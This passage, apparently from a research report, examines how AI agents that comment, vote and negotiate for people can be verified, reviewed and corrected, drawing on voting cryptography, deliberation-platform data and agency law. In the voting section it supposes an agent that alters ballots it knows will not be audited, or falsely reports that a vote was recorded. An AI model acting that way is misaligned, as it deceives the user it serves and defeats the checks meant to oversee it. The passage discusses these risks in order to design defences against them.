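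The user can keep the record encrypted and hold the key herself. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that is encrypted by default but can reveal one event at a time. If she stored a year's 60 comments in a Merkle tree, six hash values would be enough to prove that one comment was among them, without revealing the others.

Encrypting the user's stored profile doesn't hide it from the model's provider, because the model has to read it in plain text. She could run a model on her own computer, though it would probably be less capable than the best commercial ones. A simpler precaution is to send the model only the parts of her profile that the task requires, leaving out her views on abortion, for example, when it writes a comment about oven rules.

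Some ways of checking a model make the privacy problem worse. Solberg warns that when Sable proves several requests together, everyone who checks the proof can learn all the prompts in it. An AI representative's prompt contains at least part of its user's profile.

Courts and investigators may also demand the record. If the provider holds the key, it can hand over a readable copy. If only the user holds the key, they have to ask her for a readable copy, so she at least learns of the demand. A provider's promise to delete data may not protect her. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted several months and covered conversations of people who had nothing to do with the case.

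Deleting an entry from a hash chain would normally look like tampering. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by erasing the entry's encrypted contents but keeping its hash, so the chain still passes verification. The log still shows that an action took place and what was decided, which may reveal a good deal if, for example, the docket was about a clinic. For short entries such as votes, the system should also erase the random number added before hashing, because somebody who obtains it could guess the contents.

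Deleting her own record also leaves the comment in the district's file, which is generally public, and may destroy the only evidence that the agent misrepresented her. She could keep the full entry until the district's decision is final and the time to challenge it has passed, then delete everything except the receipt.

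## Checking a vote that must stay secret

The baker's comment goes into a public file, so a signed receipt for it does her no harm, but a receipt for a secret vote is dangerous. Suppose a housing cooperative elects its board online by secret ballot, and a member's agent votes for her. If she has a signed record of the vote, a board member who wants to keep his seat can ask to see it, and so can her husband or somebody offering $20 a vote. According to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, voters should be unable to prove to anyone how they voted, even if they want to. That rules out much of the evidence a user would want from her agent.

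### The three checks

A voting system is end-to-end verifiable if voters can check that it recorded and counted their votes correctly, without trusting its software or the officials who run it. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) starts from the simplest possible version, in which officials publish every voter's name next to her vote. Everyone can check her own entry and add up the total, but no vote is secret. Pseudonyms help only a little, because voters can reveal theirs under pressure, and dishonest officials could give one pseudonym to two people who are likely to vote the same way. Both would find a correct entry, and the officials could cast the spare vote as they liked.

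Verifiable systems therefore publish encrypted votes. The encryption adds a random number to each vote, so two votes for the same candidate look different.

| Check | What it establishes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Cast as intended | The encrypted vote contains the voter's choice | The voter, while she is voting |
| Recorded as cast | The public list includes exactly that encrypted vote | The voter, or anyone she gives her code to |
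| Counted as recorded | The announced result matches the list | Anyone |

For the third check, officials have to count the votes without revealing who cast them. They can shuffle the encrypted votes before decrypting them, and publish a mathematical proof that they changed none. Or they can use a kind of encryption that lets them add votes while they are still encrypted. They count each yes as 1 and each no as 0, combine all the votes into one encrypted total, decrypt only that total and prove that it is right.

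These methods help only if people use them. In November 2023 the city of College Park, Maryland, used ElectionGuard, open-source software that gives each voter a code for finding their encrypted ballot on a website. *ElectionGuard in College Park City Elections in 2023* (Quesenbery, Baumeister and colleagues, 2024) reports that 43% of the voters interviewed planned to use their codes. The city had 962 in-person voters. The website recorded 52 successful look-ups by QR code and between 100 and 400 by typed code, but some people may have looked more than once.

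Even 52 checks by different voters would probably reveal a large loss of ballots. If 50 of the 962 ballots had gone missing at random, the chance that none of the 52 voters noticed would be about 6%. If only two had gone missing, that chance would be about 89%.

An agent could easily do this check for its user, because comparing a code with a list doesn't reveal how she voted. She should use a different program from the one that voted, since an agent that failed to send her vote might also falsely report finding it.

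### Receipt-freeness and coercion resistance

A voting system is receipt-free if a voter can't prove how she voted, even if she wants to. The code she takes home must therefore not reveal her choice to anyone else.

*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) describes three attacks that can succeed even when ballots are secret. If the public list shows who has voted, a coercer can order people not to vote and punish those who do. He can also make many people in a district that favours his opponent submit ballots filled in at random, which reduces the opponent's votes even though nobody learns what each person chose. Or he can take a voter's secret key and vote in her place. A voting system is coercion-resistant if the coercer can't tell whether the voter obeyed him.

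The last of these attacks poses a problem for AI representatives, because a user who gives her agent a key so that it can vote does technically the same thing as a user who sells her key. The voting system receives a valid ballot in both cases, so a system that makes sold keys worthless will probably make honest delegation harder as well.

### The Benaloh challenge

"Cast as intended" is the hardest of the three checks. A voter can't read her encrypted vote, and if the device proved to her what was in it, she could show the proof to a buyer. Josh Benaloh's solution, which goes back to *Simple Verifiable Elections* (2006), is to let voters inspect ballots that they don't cast. Benaloh (2007), in *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing*, sets out the procedure for a polling station:

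1. The voter enters her choice on the device.
2. The device encrypts the choice and prints the encrypted vote, or a fingerprint of it, on a receipt that she can't see yet. It can't change the vote after this point.
3. The device asks whether she wants to cast this vote.
4. If she says yes, the device signs the encrypted vote and releases the receipt, which she can later compare with the public list.
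5. If she says no, the device prints her choice and the random number it used. Anyone can now repeat the encryption and see whether the result matches the receipt. This ballot doesn't count, and she starts again.

The receipt stays hidden until the voter decides whether to cast the ballot or open it, because a coercer could otherwise use it. He might tell her to cast the ballot if the encrypted vote is an odd number and to open it if it is even. She would then have to prepare every ballot the way he wants, in case she has to open it. Benaloh calculates that a coercer could ensure that anyone who tried to cheat him had at least a 25% chance of being caught.

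If a device alters 5% of votes at random and voters open 20 ballots, the chance that at least one of them is an altered ballot is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the device alters 5% of votes, it takes 59 challenges to have a 95% chance of exposing it. If it alters only 1%, 20 challenges have an 18% chance of exposing it, and reaching 95% takes 299.

Voters benefit from each other's challenges. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) points out that an auditor who catches even one machine altering votes, anywhere in a county, has found evidence of a serious crime. If voters challenge one ballot in every hundred, a fraud that alters 300 votes has about a 5% chance of going undetected. This works well for a national election, where 300 votes seldom matter. In the cooperative, ten altered votes might decide who sits on the board, and the same rate of challenges would catch the fraud less than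 10% of the time.

The protection for any one voter is weaker. *OpenVoting* (2019) objects that voters never open the ballots they cast, and that a device could cheat just the voters who seem unlikely to challenge. Culnane and Teague argued that officials can't give voters any sensible rule for when to challenge, because a corrupt device would exploit it. Jamroga (2023), in *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge*, disagrees. He suggests that the voter open her first ballot with some fixed probability and, if she does, always cast the second.

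Suppose, in his model, that the attacker loses eight times as much by being caught as he gains by stealing a vote. If the voter opens her first ballot slightly more than one time in ten, the attacker does best when the device encrypts the first ballot correctly and alters the vote only on the second. Her vote then goes through unaltered almost nine times in ten, even though the device is corrupt and the attacker knows her strategy. That seems good enough to answer Culnane and Teague, but it depends on voters choosing at random, and few people would do that in a polling booth.

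### When the agent makes the choice

The Benaloh challenge checks whether the encrypted ballot matches the choice that was entered. If the member's agent has misread her profile and enters the wrong candidate, an opened ballot will show that same candidate, and the challenge will find no error. The vote can pass all three checks and still be the opposite of what she wanted. The cryptography shows that the agent's choice was counted, but only testing how faithfully the agent represents her, before the vote, can give her reason to think it chose what she wanted.

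An agent could make the challenge more effective by opening 59 ballots in the time a person needs for one. But if the same software fills in the ballots, encrypts them and decides which to open, it can alter one it won't open and avoid detection. Benaloh insisted that the encrypting device receive no information about who the voter is or how likely she is to challenge, but a personal agent may have years of notes on her habits. The challenges should therefore come from a separate program, or from the user herself at moments the agent can't predict.

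The agent also learns the vote, and its provider may too. Some voting systems hide the vote even from the voter's own device. *Short Voting Codes For Practical Code Voting* (2023) describes a system in which each voter enters a code instead of a candidate's name. The codes differ from voter to voter, so the device can't tell which candidate the voter chose. Codes can't hide the vote from an agent that makes the choice itself.

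A log of the vote is also a problem, since an entry signed by the agent is proof of how the user voted. For secret votes, a log that the user can edit is safer than a tamper-evident one. She can still read it, but a vote buyer has no reason to believe it. This doesn't help if the provider keeps a copy that she can't edit, because a court or a determined employer might obtain it.

*Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Unveils “Paranoid Mode” Privacy Stack For AI Agents* (Faridi, 2026) describes experimental software, built by Buterin, that sits between a personal agent and an outside model. The software pays anonymously, hides where the request comes from, and handles the prompt on the user's own device to limit the sensitive details that leave it. This could keep the model's provider from learning whose vote it is. But the model still has to read some of the user's views, and an unusual set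 of views can identify a person.

A vote buyer could pay members to install an agent that he has instructed, so he may not need to see the vote. Hardware attestation, which would let a member confirm which agent ran, would also let the buyer confirm it.

### Three designs

The cooperative could let agents advise and have members cast their own votes. It could let agents vote by default and give members a secret way to override them. Or it could make all votes public.

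| | The agent advises | The agent votes unless overridden | Votes are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention the user needs | Some for every vote | Some for the votes she cares about | None until she reviews the results |
| Her protection against a wrong vote | She makes the choice | She can replace the agent's vote | She can see the error, often too late |
| What a buyer can learn | What the agent recommended | How the agent voted, but not whether that vote counted | How she voted |
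| Main weakness | People too busy to vote still don't vote | Complicated, and untested with agents | Votes are easy to buy |

An agent that only advises, leaving the user to cast the vote, fits best with the methods above. A record of the agent's recommendation doesn't prove how the user voted, so she can keep it and let a vote buyer think she followed it. The project BeTrueCore prefers this division of roles. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* accepts that turnout is low in online organisations but calls for returning the vote to people and protecting it with cryptography.

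The member should still vote in a program that her agent can't see or control. Such a program is hard to check even when no agent is involved. Estonia has held elections online for more than 15 years, but its electoral committee narrowly rejected voting by phone for the 2025 local elections because of concerns about auditing, according to Baltic News' *Estonia's mobile voting delayed by auditing concerns* (2025). One argument in a case before the Supreme Court of Estonia (2025) was that a voter can't independently verify an app she downloads from an app store.

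Estonia also has the nearest working example of an override. Voters can vote online as often as they like and only the last vote counts, but a paper ballot replaces any online vote. ERR News' *Almost 2,000 people 'canceled' e-vote with paper ballot* reports that almost 274,000 people voted online in the 2021 local elections, and 23,600 of them did so more than once. So some voters do use the override, though the figures don't show whether they were escaping pressure or had changed their minds.

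The Estonian override isn't fully secret. According to the election website Valimised.ee, the voting application asks for confirmation when somebody who has already voted tries to vote again. A man who had ordered his wife not to vote could find out whether she had disobeyed by making her log in.

Juels and colleagues offer better protection. In their system, a voter under pressure can give the coercer a fake credential. Ballots cast with it look normal, but the officials' software drops them before the count, without revealing whose they were. The voter casts her real vote separately.

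A cooperative could adapt this by giving each member one credential for her agent and another for herself, with a rule that her own vote silently replaces the agent's. The agent could then report every vote to her in full. A buyer who saw the report would learn how the agent voted but not whether its vote counted, so the member could supervise her agent without creating a receipt. She would have to override it from another device, because otherwise the agent might find out about the override.

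This design can't protect somebody whose coercer stands beside her until voting closes, or takes both credentials when she registers. It can also fail in a small electorate. If the cooperative has only 12 members and the results show that one of them overrode an agent, suspicion will fall on very few people. The system designed by Juels and colleagues has a similar leak, which they suggest people hide by casting extra invalid ballots. In large electorates the difficulty is computing time, which in their system grows with the square of the number of voters, so going from 1,000 voters to 100,000 would take 10,000 times as much work.

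### Agents that vote in public

Members of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on blockchains, vote with tokens, mostly in public. AI delegates already work in some DAOs, but they are rarer than the publicity suggests. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) classified 855 projects that combine AI with blockchains and found only 10 that describe agents taking part in governance. One is Governatooorr, a delegate from the project Autonolas.

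The software group Blockful runs AI delegates on its own servers. According to Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance*, each delegate reads new proposals and votes according to the organisation's constitution and a published "bias". One delegate in the DAO that runs the Ethereum Name Service favours public goods. Users choose among the delegates or write a new one, so the delegates are more like small political parties than personal representatives. Public voting has the advantage that anyone can check whether the public-goods delegate keeps to its declared bias. A user has no grounds to complain that it misunderstood her views, because it was never presented as knowing them.

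The NEAR Foundation, which supports another blockchain, plans delegates that are closer to AI representatives. They would begin by giving advice and later vote according to users' predicted preferences. CoinCentral's *Near Foundation Unveils AI Delegates to Boost DAO Voting Participation* reports that the foundation promises cryptographic proof of how it trained each delegate. Such a proof might show that a user's data went into the training, but it couldn't show that the delegate had learned the user's preferences correctly.

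Researchers can also use public records to study agents on a large scale, but they have to choose the right comparison. *DAO-AI* (2025) found that an agent's simulated votes matched the final outcomes of DAO proposals about 93% of the time. This measures agreement with the winning side, so an agent with this score would poorly represent a member who usually votes with the losing side.

Making votes public also makes them easy to buy. A buyer can look up the vote before paying, or write a program that pays automatically once the vote appears. Users vote under account numbers rather than names, but this keeps their votes secret only until somebody links the account to its owner.

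In February 2026, Buterin proposed combining personal agents with secret voting. Rodrigues (2026) reports that an AI model trained on each member's values would vote on routine matters and refer only critical ones to the member. According to a report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, members would use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they are eligible to vote without revealing their account or their choice. The agent would process private information inside secure hardware, or split the calculations among several computers so that no single computer has all the information.

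This would protect a member who wants to keep her vote secret. It wouldn't stop a member from selling her vote, since she could still give the buyer her keys or let him write her agent's instructions. To prevent that, the proposal would need something like the secret override.

Secrecy would also hide voters whom other members have good reason to watch. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 370 proposals in two large DAOs, Compound and Uniswap, which found that as few as three to five voters could decide most votes. The paper adds that no DAO currently limits the voting power of AI agents. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes, as its final stage, an organisation in which agents simulating groups of stakeholders make every decision without human oversight. If those agents voted in secret, nobody could tell which one had gone wrong.

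Members of parliament normally vote in public because they answer to the people they represent, while citizens vote in secret because they answer to nobody. This is a reasonable precedent for an AI delegate that holds many people's votes, which should also vote in public. NEAR's governance body already applies this standard to its endorsed delegates, who must take part in at least 80% of votes and publish their reasons, according to House of Stake's *Delegates and participants*. An agent that casts one member's own vote should keep it secret, so the member must either accept weaker evidence of what the agent did or mark the ballot herself.

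## Reviewing the agent's work and correcting it

Most of what an AI representative says is public, so its user can read it afterwards without the risks of a secret vote. But this review only works if she comes back. The best evidence on whether people do is from Habermolt, a platform where agents deliberate for absent users. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 debates, and its 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions.

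### How Habermolt works

A new user starts by chatting with her agent. The agent's instructions, which Low and colleagues publish, are to keep its messages short, ask one question at a time and save anything meaningful about her values to her profile. The profile is a single free-text document that the agent uses in every debate. If she asks the agent to join a debate, it first interviews her on that topic.

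The agent's questions can shape the person's answers. Low and Duys give the example of a debate on banning social media for under-15s. A parent may lean towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

When the agent joins a debate on its own schedule, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences. The first sentence states the position of the person it represents, and the second gives her strongest reason. The agent must not use words such as "however". If the profile doesn't clearly indicate her position, the agent is supposed to write that she has no clear position.

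She can change any of this later.

| Item | What the agent bases it on | What an edit affects |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Chats and interviews with her | Everything the agent writes afterwards |
| Opinion | Her profile | Her position in one debate |
| Proposed group statement | Her profile and everyone's opinions | One of the candidates in one debate |
| Ranking of the candidates | Her profile, her opinion and all the candidates | Possibly the winner of one debate |

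The person can edit an opinion, ask the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it. A weekly email shows them something the agent recently did and links to the page where they can correct it.

### Why so few people revise

Only 8 of the 91 users (9%) with an agent hosted on Habermolt had ever revised an opinion, but 18% of opinions had changed. Perhaps a few very active users made most of the changes, or the agents updated some opinions themselves, which their instructions allow.

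The other 83 users may simply have been satisfied. In the study of 746 participants by Anthis and colleagues, people generally felt that their agents represented them accurately. But satisfaction could explain the Habermolt figure only if the agents were extremely accurate. They had written about 15 opinions each on average. If one opinion in 20 misrepresented the user, the chance that a user with 15 opinions had something to correct would be

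1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

If only the 9% of users who revised something had agents that made mistakes, the agents would have been wrong in only about one of every 160 opinions. This is a rough estimate, because some agents write far more than others and people may let small errors pass. Still, that error rate would be surprisingly low, given that the agents in the Stanford class matched their students on only 62% of votes.

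Low and Duys put more weight on low stakes. They argue that people don't check their agents when the result won't change anything, and a Habermolt debate binds nobody. One of the interviews shown by Low and colleagues is about bananas and blueberries. The winning statements also tend to be vague, and a user has little reason to correct her agent's opinion if the debate ends in a statement that AI should be transparent. Two AI judges rated the winning statements from ten debates on a scale from 1 (a bare principle) to 5 (a drafted policy), and their average scores were 2.2 and 1.5.

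Users may leave an agent's opinion unrevised because they are satisfied with it, or because they ignored the weekly email and never saw it. To tell the difference, a platform would need to know which opinions users had opened. Until it does, a body that receives these opinions shouldn't treat an unrevised one as approved.

### Signs of errors

There is some evidence that users had things to correct. One sign is the similarity between unprompted opinions, mentioned earlier.

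| How the opinion was written | Number of opinions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| By a Habermolt agent acting alone | 766 | 0.745 |
| By an agent hosted elsewhere | 107 | 0.747 |
| After an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

The agents hosted elsewhere probably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as alike. Opinions based on longer profiles were, if anything, slightly more alike, with a correlation of 0.15 between a profile's length and its opinion's similarity to the others. Low and colleagues suggest that the opinion a model tends to produce on a topic may be replacing the user's own.

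That is plausible, but people who sit through an interview may also hold more unusual views than people who don't. A better test would have the same agents write opinions before and after an interview, and ask their users which version was right.

A few users also explained what their agents had got wrong. They sent 15 complaints in 12 exchanges with their agents, and nine of the exchanges ended with a saved revision. These counts can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because about half of the complaints followed an email from the researchers pointing out opinions that seemed likely to be wrong.

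Some users toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting". Others added what the agent had left out, such as open-source models in an opinion that favoured only proprietary ones. One user couldn't understand the agent's opinion at all and asked for simpler language.

The agents' instructions may have caused the first two kinds of error. They ban "however" and similar phrases to stop agents from writing balanced summaries that fit anybody. But when a resident wants a bus lane only if the loading bays stay, that condition is part of her position, and an agent with these instructions could easily drop it.

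Asking the agent for a rewrite doesn't always work. One user objected to the agent's conclusion in favour of world government, saying that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent accepted the point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up. In two of the nine saved revisions, users had added whole sentences by hand.

Corrections can also make things worse when the agent is better at the task than its user. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people played a trading game with help from an AI model. The model's proposals created more value for the group than the players' own, but many players changed or ignored them and ended up making the kinds of trade that people make without help. A user is the authority on her own political opinions, so this problem doesn't arise when she corrects how her agent states them, but she may still get a worse result if she overrides its tactics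 in a negotiation.

### Why old statements stay wrong

Suppose the resident's agent has commented on 12 streets, using a profile that contains only "supports bus lanes". She corrects the twelfth comment, and the platform adds the loading bays to her profile. The agent's next comment should mention them, but the first 11 comments remain unchanged.

Habermolt works the same way. The agent writes each opinion as a separate text, based on the profile as it was that day, and there is no record of which part of the profile led to which opinion. The user therefore has to find and correct old opinions one by one. As Low and colleagues point out, this burden grows with the agent's activity, so the users who benefit most from the platform have the most to correct.

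They suggest dividing the profile into separate entries and linking each to the contributions it influenced. If "supports bus lanes" were an entry of its own, correcting it could bring up all 12 comments. The links might be incomplete, though, because a model's account of what influenced it is unreliable.

The platform could also find old errors by having the agent write each old comment again, several times from the old profile and several times from the corrected one, and flagging those where the position changes. This would use computing time instead of the resident's time.

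The platform could draft corrections to the flagged comments for her to approve, but it shouldn't replace the comments automatically. One of the streets may have no shops, and doing so would put up to 11 more statements she hasn't read under her name. If a consultation has already closed, whether she can still withdraw her comment depends on the rules of the body that received it.

### An error or a change of mind

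A user who edits her agent's work may be correcting a misrepresentation of her views, or she may have changed her mind, perhaps after reading what the group agreed. Low and colleagues suggest asking her which it was, because the platform should respond differently to each.

| | The agent was wrong | She changed her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier statements | They were never her view, so she should be able to correct them | They were her view at the time and can stand, with their dates |
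| Profile | Replace the mistaken entry | Add a new entry and keep the old one with its date |
| Agent's fidelity score | Count an error | Count nothing |

Suppose a user reviews 100 of her agent's statements and changes ten, six because she has changed her mind and four because the agent misstated her views. The agent's error rate is 4%, but a platform that counts every edit as an error would report 10%, and she might stop using an agent that represents her fairly well. A platform that counts every edit as a change of mind would report no errors.

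The body receiving the opinions also needs to know why people revised them. If 300 people revise their opinions after a council publishes a traffic study, the council will want to know whether the study persuaded them or their agents had misunderstood their views.

The user may not be sure what she originally thought, because she may find the group's statement convincing and come to believe she always agreed with it. The original interview is the best evidence, because it contains her own words from before the debate. Sometimes she had no view and the agent guessed. The platform should then record that she had no view, and the agent should ask her next time.

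### Choosing which statements to review

A user whose agent writes 200 statements a year will probably not read them all. Suppose ten of the 200 misrepresent her and she checks ten at random. The chance that she finds at least one of the errors is

1 − (190/200 × 189/199 × … × 181/191) ≈ 41%.

If she checks 20, the chance rises to 66%. She would have to check 51 to reach 95%, or about one a week for a year. A random check also shows roughly how accurate the agent is overall. If she checks 51 statements and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than ten of the 200 are wrong.

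To save the user time, Habermolt's weekly email leads with the unreviewed action that an AI model estimates is most likely to misrepresent her. This could work much better than random checks, but the model judges the risk by comparing each action with her stored profile. If the profile is wrong, a statement that repeats the mistake will look safe.

To compare the methods, suppose five of the ten wrong statements contradict her profile and the other five follow from a mistake in it. Suppose also that the model ranks four of the contradictions among its ten riskiest statements, with three in the top five, and gives low risk scores to all five statements that follow from the mistake.

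| What she checks | Wrong statements found, on average | Chance of finding one caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at random | 0.5 | 23% |
| The ten riskiest | 4 | 0% |
| The five riskiest and five others at random | 3.2 | 12% |

Checking the riskiest statements finds eight times as many errors as checking at random, but it never leads the reviewer to the mistake in the profile, which will keep producing new errors. Mixing the two methods is a reasonable compromise, though its 12% chance of finding such an error is still poor.

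She could also read the profile, which should take only a few minutes. She would quickly notice a false statement, but she might well overlook an omission, because "supports bus lanes" is true, though incomplete. The model could help by comparing the agent's statements with the full interviews instead of the profile, since the interviews still mention the loading bays.

The app should ask her what she thinks of the bus lane before it shows her the agent's comment, as in a test with held-back questions. She would then be more likely to notice the missing condition.

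### Project Deal

Even a user who reviews everything her agent did may not notice that another agent would have got her a better result. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent had $100 to spend. For a week the agents advertised, haggled and made deals without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then exchanged the goods.

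Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, including the only one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know about this difference.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
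| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The first three differences are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in satisfaction could easily be. The median price was only $12, so two or three dollars mattered. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was.

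The 69 people made 186 deals, so each took part in about five on average. A weaker agent therefore cost its user very roughly $13 in worse prices, and the user also missed two deals.

The participants didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. They also ranked what they had bought and sold in each of the four versions. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku.

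The ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds. The result would have been statistically significant only if the 28 people had split at least 20 to 8. Even if three-quarters of people really preferred their Opus results, a sample of this size would still fail to produce a significant result one time in four. People may also have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars. The participants were volunteers from the staff of Anthropic, which sells both models. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users of weaker agents can lose substantial amounts of money to users of stronger ones.

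A person who reads an agent's whole negotiation might still not notice that the deal was poor. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of AI agents negotiated and reached a deal 96.2% of the time, in about six turns on average. Their transcripts read like competent bargaining, but the average deal lost 20.5% of the value that the two sides could have shared. In 76.6% of deals, the agents failed to get the best result on an issue where both sides wanted the same thing. A deal picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have lost only 3.7 percentage points more.

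### How far a market resembles politics

Unequal agents may be even harder to notice in politics than in a market, where prices make results easy to compare. The bicycle's seller can see that $65 is better than $38 once somebody shows her both figures. But a resident whose street gets no bus lane can't tell whether a better agent would have won the argument or her neighbours just didn't want the lane.

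On the other hand, political procedures often limit what a clever agent can gain; for example, a person whose agent runs on a stronger model still has only one vote. The lesson from the market applies mainly where agents argue, draft texts or trade concessions, as they did in the budget discussions that Anthis and colleagues simulated. In those discussions, too, the model behind an agent affected its influence.

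Instructions mattered more in those discussions than in the market. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices. When Anthis and colleagues repeated their simulation using only Google's Gemini models, moving an agent from the most to the least cooperative setting brought the group's budget about three points closer to its persona's wishes. Telling the agent to state the persona's preferences as numbers brought the budget 2.45 points closer. So a user with the best model could still lose influence to someone who knew better how to instruct an agent.

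A user may also be worse off because other people know that an AI represents her. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in which three players divide 12 points and any two can make a deal. The game labelled some players as AI, although all were people. In groups with both labels, the "AI" players earned about 18% less per round. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent with each label opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

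The penalty was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. It also appeared in deals that all three players had accepted, so a user who saw that her agent had been included and had agreed to the terms would have no obvious reason to complain. The players saw each other's labels but not their own, which made the unequal treatment harder to detect. Nobody has shown that this penalty occurs when real agents discuss a bus lane, but an honest label could plausibly disadvantage its user there too.

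### Comparisons that would help users

To find out whether she is losing influence, a user needs to compare her results with other people's.

| What she wants to know | What she would need to see |
|---|---|
| Does her agent make any difference? | Results on the same topic from groups it didn't join |
| Would another model do better? | The same discussion, run again with a different model |
| Are her settings holding her back? | The average influence of agents with each setting |
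| Do people treat her agent worse because it is an AI? | Results for people with similar views who spoke for themselves |

The first comparison can change how she sees her own results. In the Gemini experiment, the final budgets were on average 75% similar to what each persona wanted. Budgets from groups the persona had never joined were 69% similar, so most of that similarity did not depend on the persona taking part.

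No user could make these comparisons from her own record alone. Anthis and colleagues needed 6,000 discussions to estimate the 1.28-point gap between the best and weakest Gemini models with a standard error (typical sampling error) of 0.26 points. This error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of discussions, so with 60 discussions it would be about 2.6 points, twice the gap.

A platform has enough data to compare models, but simple averages could be misleading because people who pay for a stronger model may also write better instructions or hold more popular views. Anthropic avoided this problem by assigning models at random. A deliberation platform could do something similar by rerunning a random sample of finished debates with the models swapped, without changing the official results. It should publish only averages over large groups, because individual results could reveal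 people's political opinions.

Platforms may not want to publish such figures, especially if their free agents do worse than their paid ones. A council could accept input only from agents whose platforms publish the figures, since users who are losing influence may never know they have a reason to ask for them.

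## Contesting what was said and undoing its effects

Suppose the baker finds comment 8,117 in the air district's docket, which has her name on it and praises the gas-oven rule she opposes. Her options depend on how the comment got there.

| Her complaint | What happened | What she can reasonably ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "I never authorised this" | Somebody else used her name | Her name off the comment |
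| "I authorised the agent, but not this statement" | Her agent misread her or ignored her instructions | A correction showing that the comment was never her view |
| "I authorised it and have changed my mind" | The agent wrote what she thought at the time | A new statement with a new date |

The district needs to tell these complaints apart because people sometimes have a reason to make the wrong one. Someone who regrets an opinion may find it less embarrassing to blame her agent. A good record usually settles the matter. If the agent got her wrong, the text won't match her instruction. If she signed the fingerprint of the final text, she can hardly deny authorising it, though she may not have read it properly.

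### What agency law would decide

Agency law determines when one person's acts count as another's. American courts usually look to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which summarizes the case law and is not a statute.

An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told it, that she wants it to act as it does, so vague mandates are risky. If the baker told her agent to oppose the rule unless it exempts small bakeries, she clearly didn't authorise it to praise the rule. But if she only told it to "comment the way I would", and her profile mentions she worries about air pollution, the agent might reasonably conclude that she wants it to praise the rule.

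Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that an agent may act for the principal. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may make agreements for the bar. Under the Restatement, her word alone wouldn't be enough, but the bar's decision to make her its manager might be. Similarly, a comment that merely claims to come from the baker's agent doesn't give the agent apparent authority, but a credential signed with the baker's key probably does.

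A credential can therefore count against her. South and colleagues argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that credentials reduce the need to rely on apparent authority, because a third party can check what the agent may do. But the district can't see her private instruction to oppose the rule, so it could reasonably treat any comment the agent files on the right docket as hers.

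If she likes an unauthorised comment, she can ratify it. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that this takes only the principal's own expression of assent, which binds her as if the agent had had actual authority when it posted. She generally has to know the important facts first, so leaving a weekly email unopened shouldn't count as ratification.

Ratification can also come too late. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the Federal Election Commission petitioned the US Supreme Court without the Solicitor General's authorisation. He approved the petition later, but the filing deadline had passed, so the Court dismissed it. By the same reasoning, the baker might not be able to validate an unauthorised comment by approving it after the comment period closes.

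She can end her agent's actual authority at any time, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. The agent's apparent authority lasts until the district no longer has good reason to believe the agent acts for her, so she has to tell the district too. In commercial dealings, a person who knows that others mistakenly believe someone is acting for her can be liable if she stays silent and they are harmed by relying on that belief.

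Shareholders can normally revoke a proxy, which authorises someone else to vote their shares, but legislation allows some proxies to be irrevocable. If the law requires a person to act herself, as it generally does for voting in a public election, an agent's act doesn't count as hers.

### Agent or tool

All this assumes that software can be an agent in the legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes an apparent consensus that it can't, and quotes the Restatement's comment that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that software, unlike a human agent, doesn't agree to act under the principal's control.

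Cheong, Hua and colleagues add in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law assumes one principal and one agent. But an AI agent's behaviour depends on the companies that train, host and adapt the model as well as on its user. The agent also has no money or reputation to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter it.

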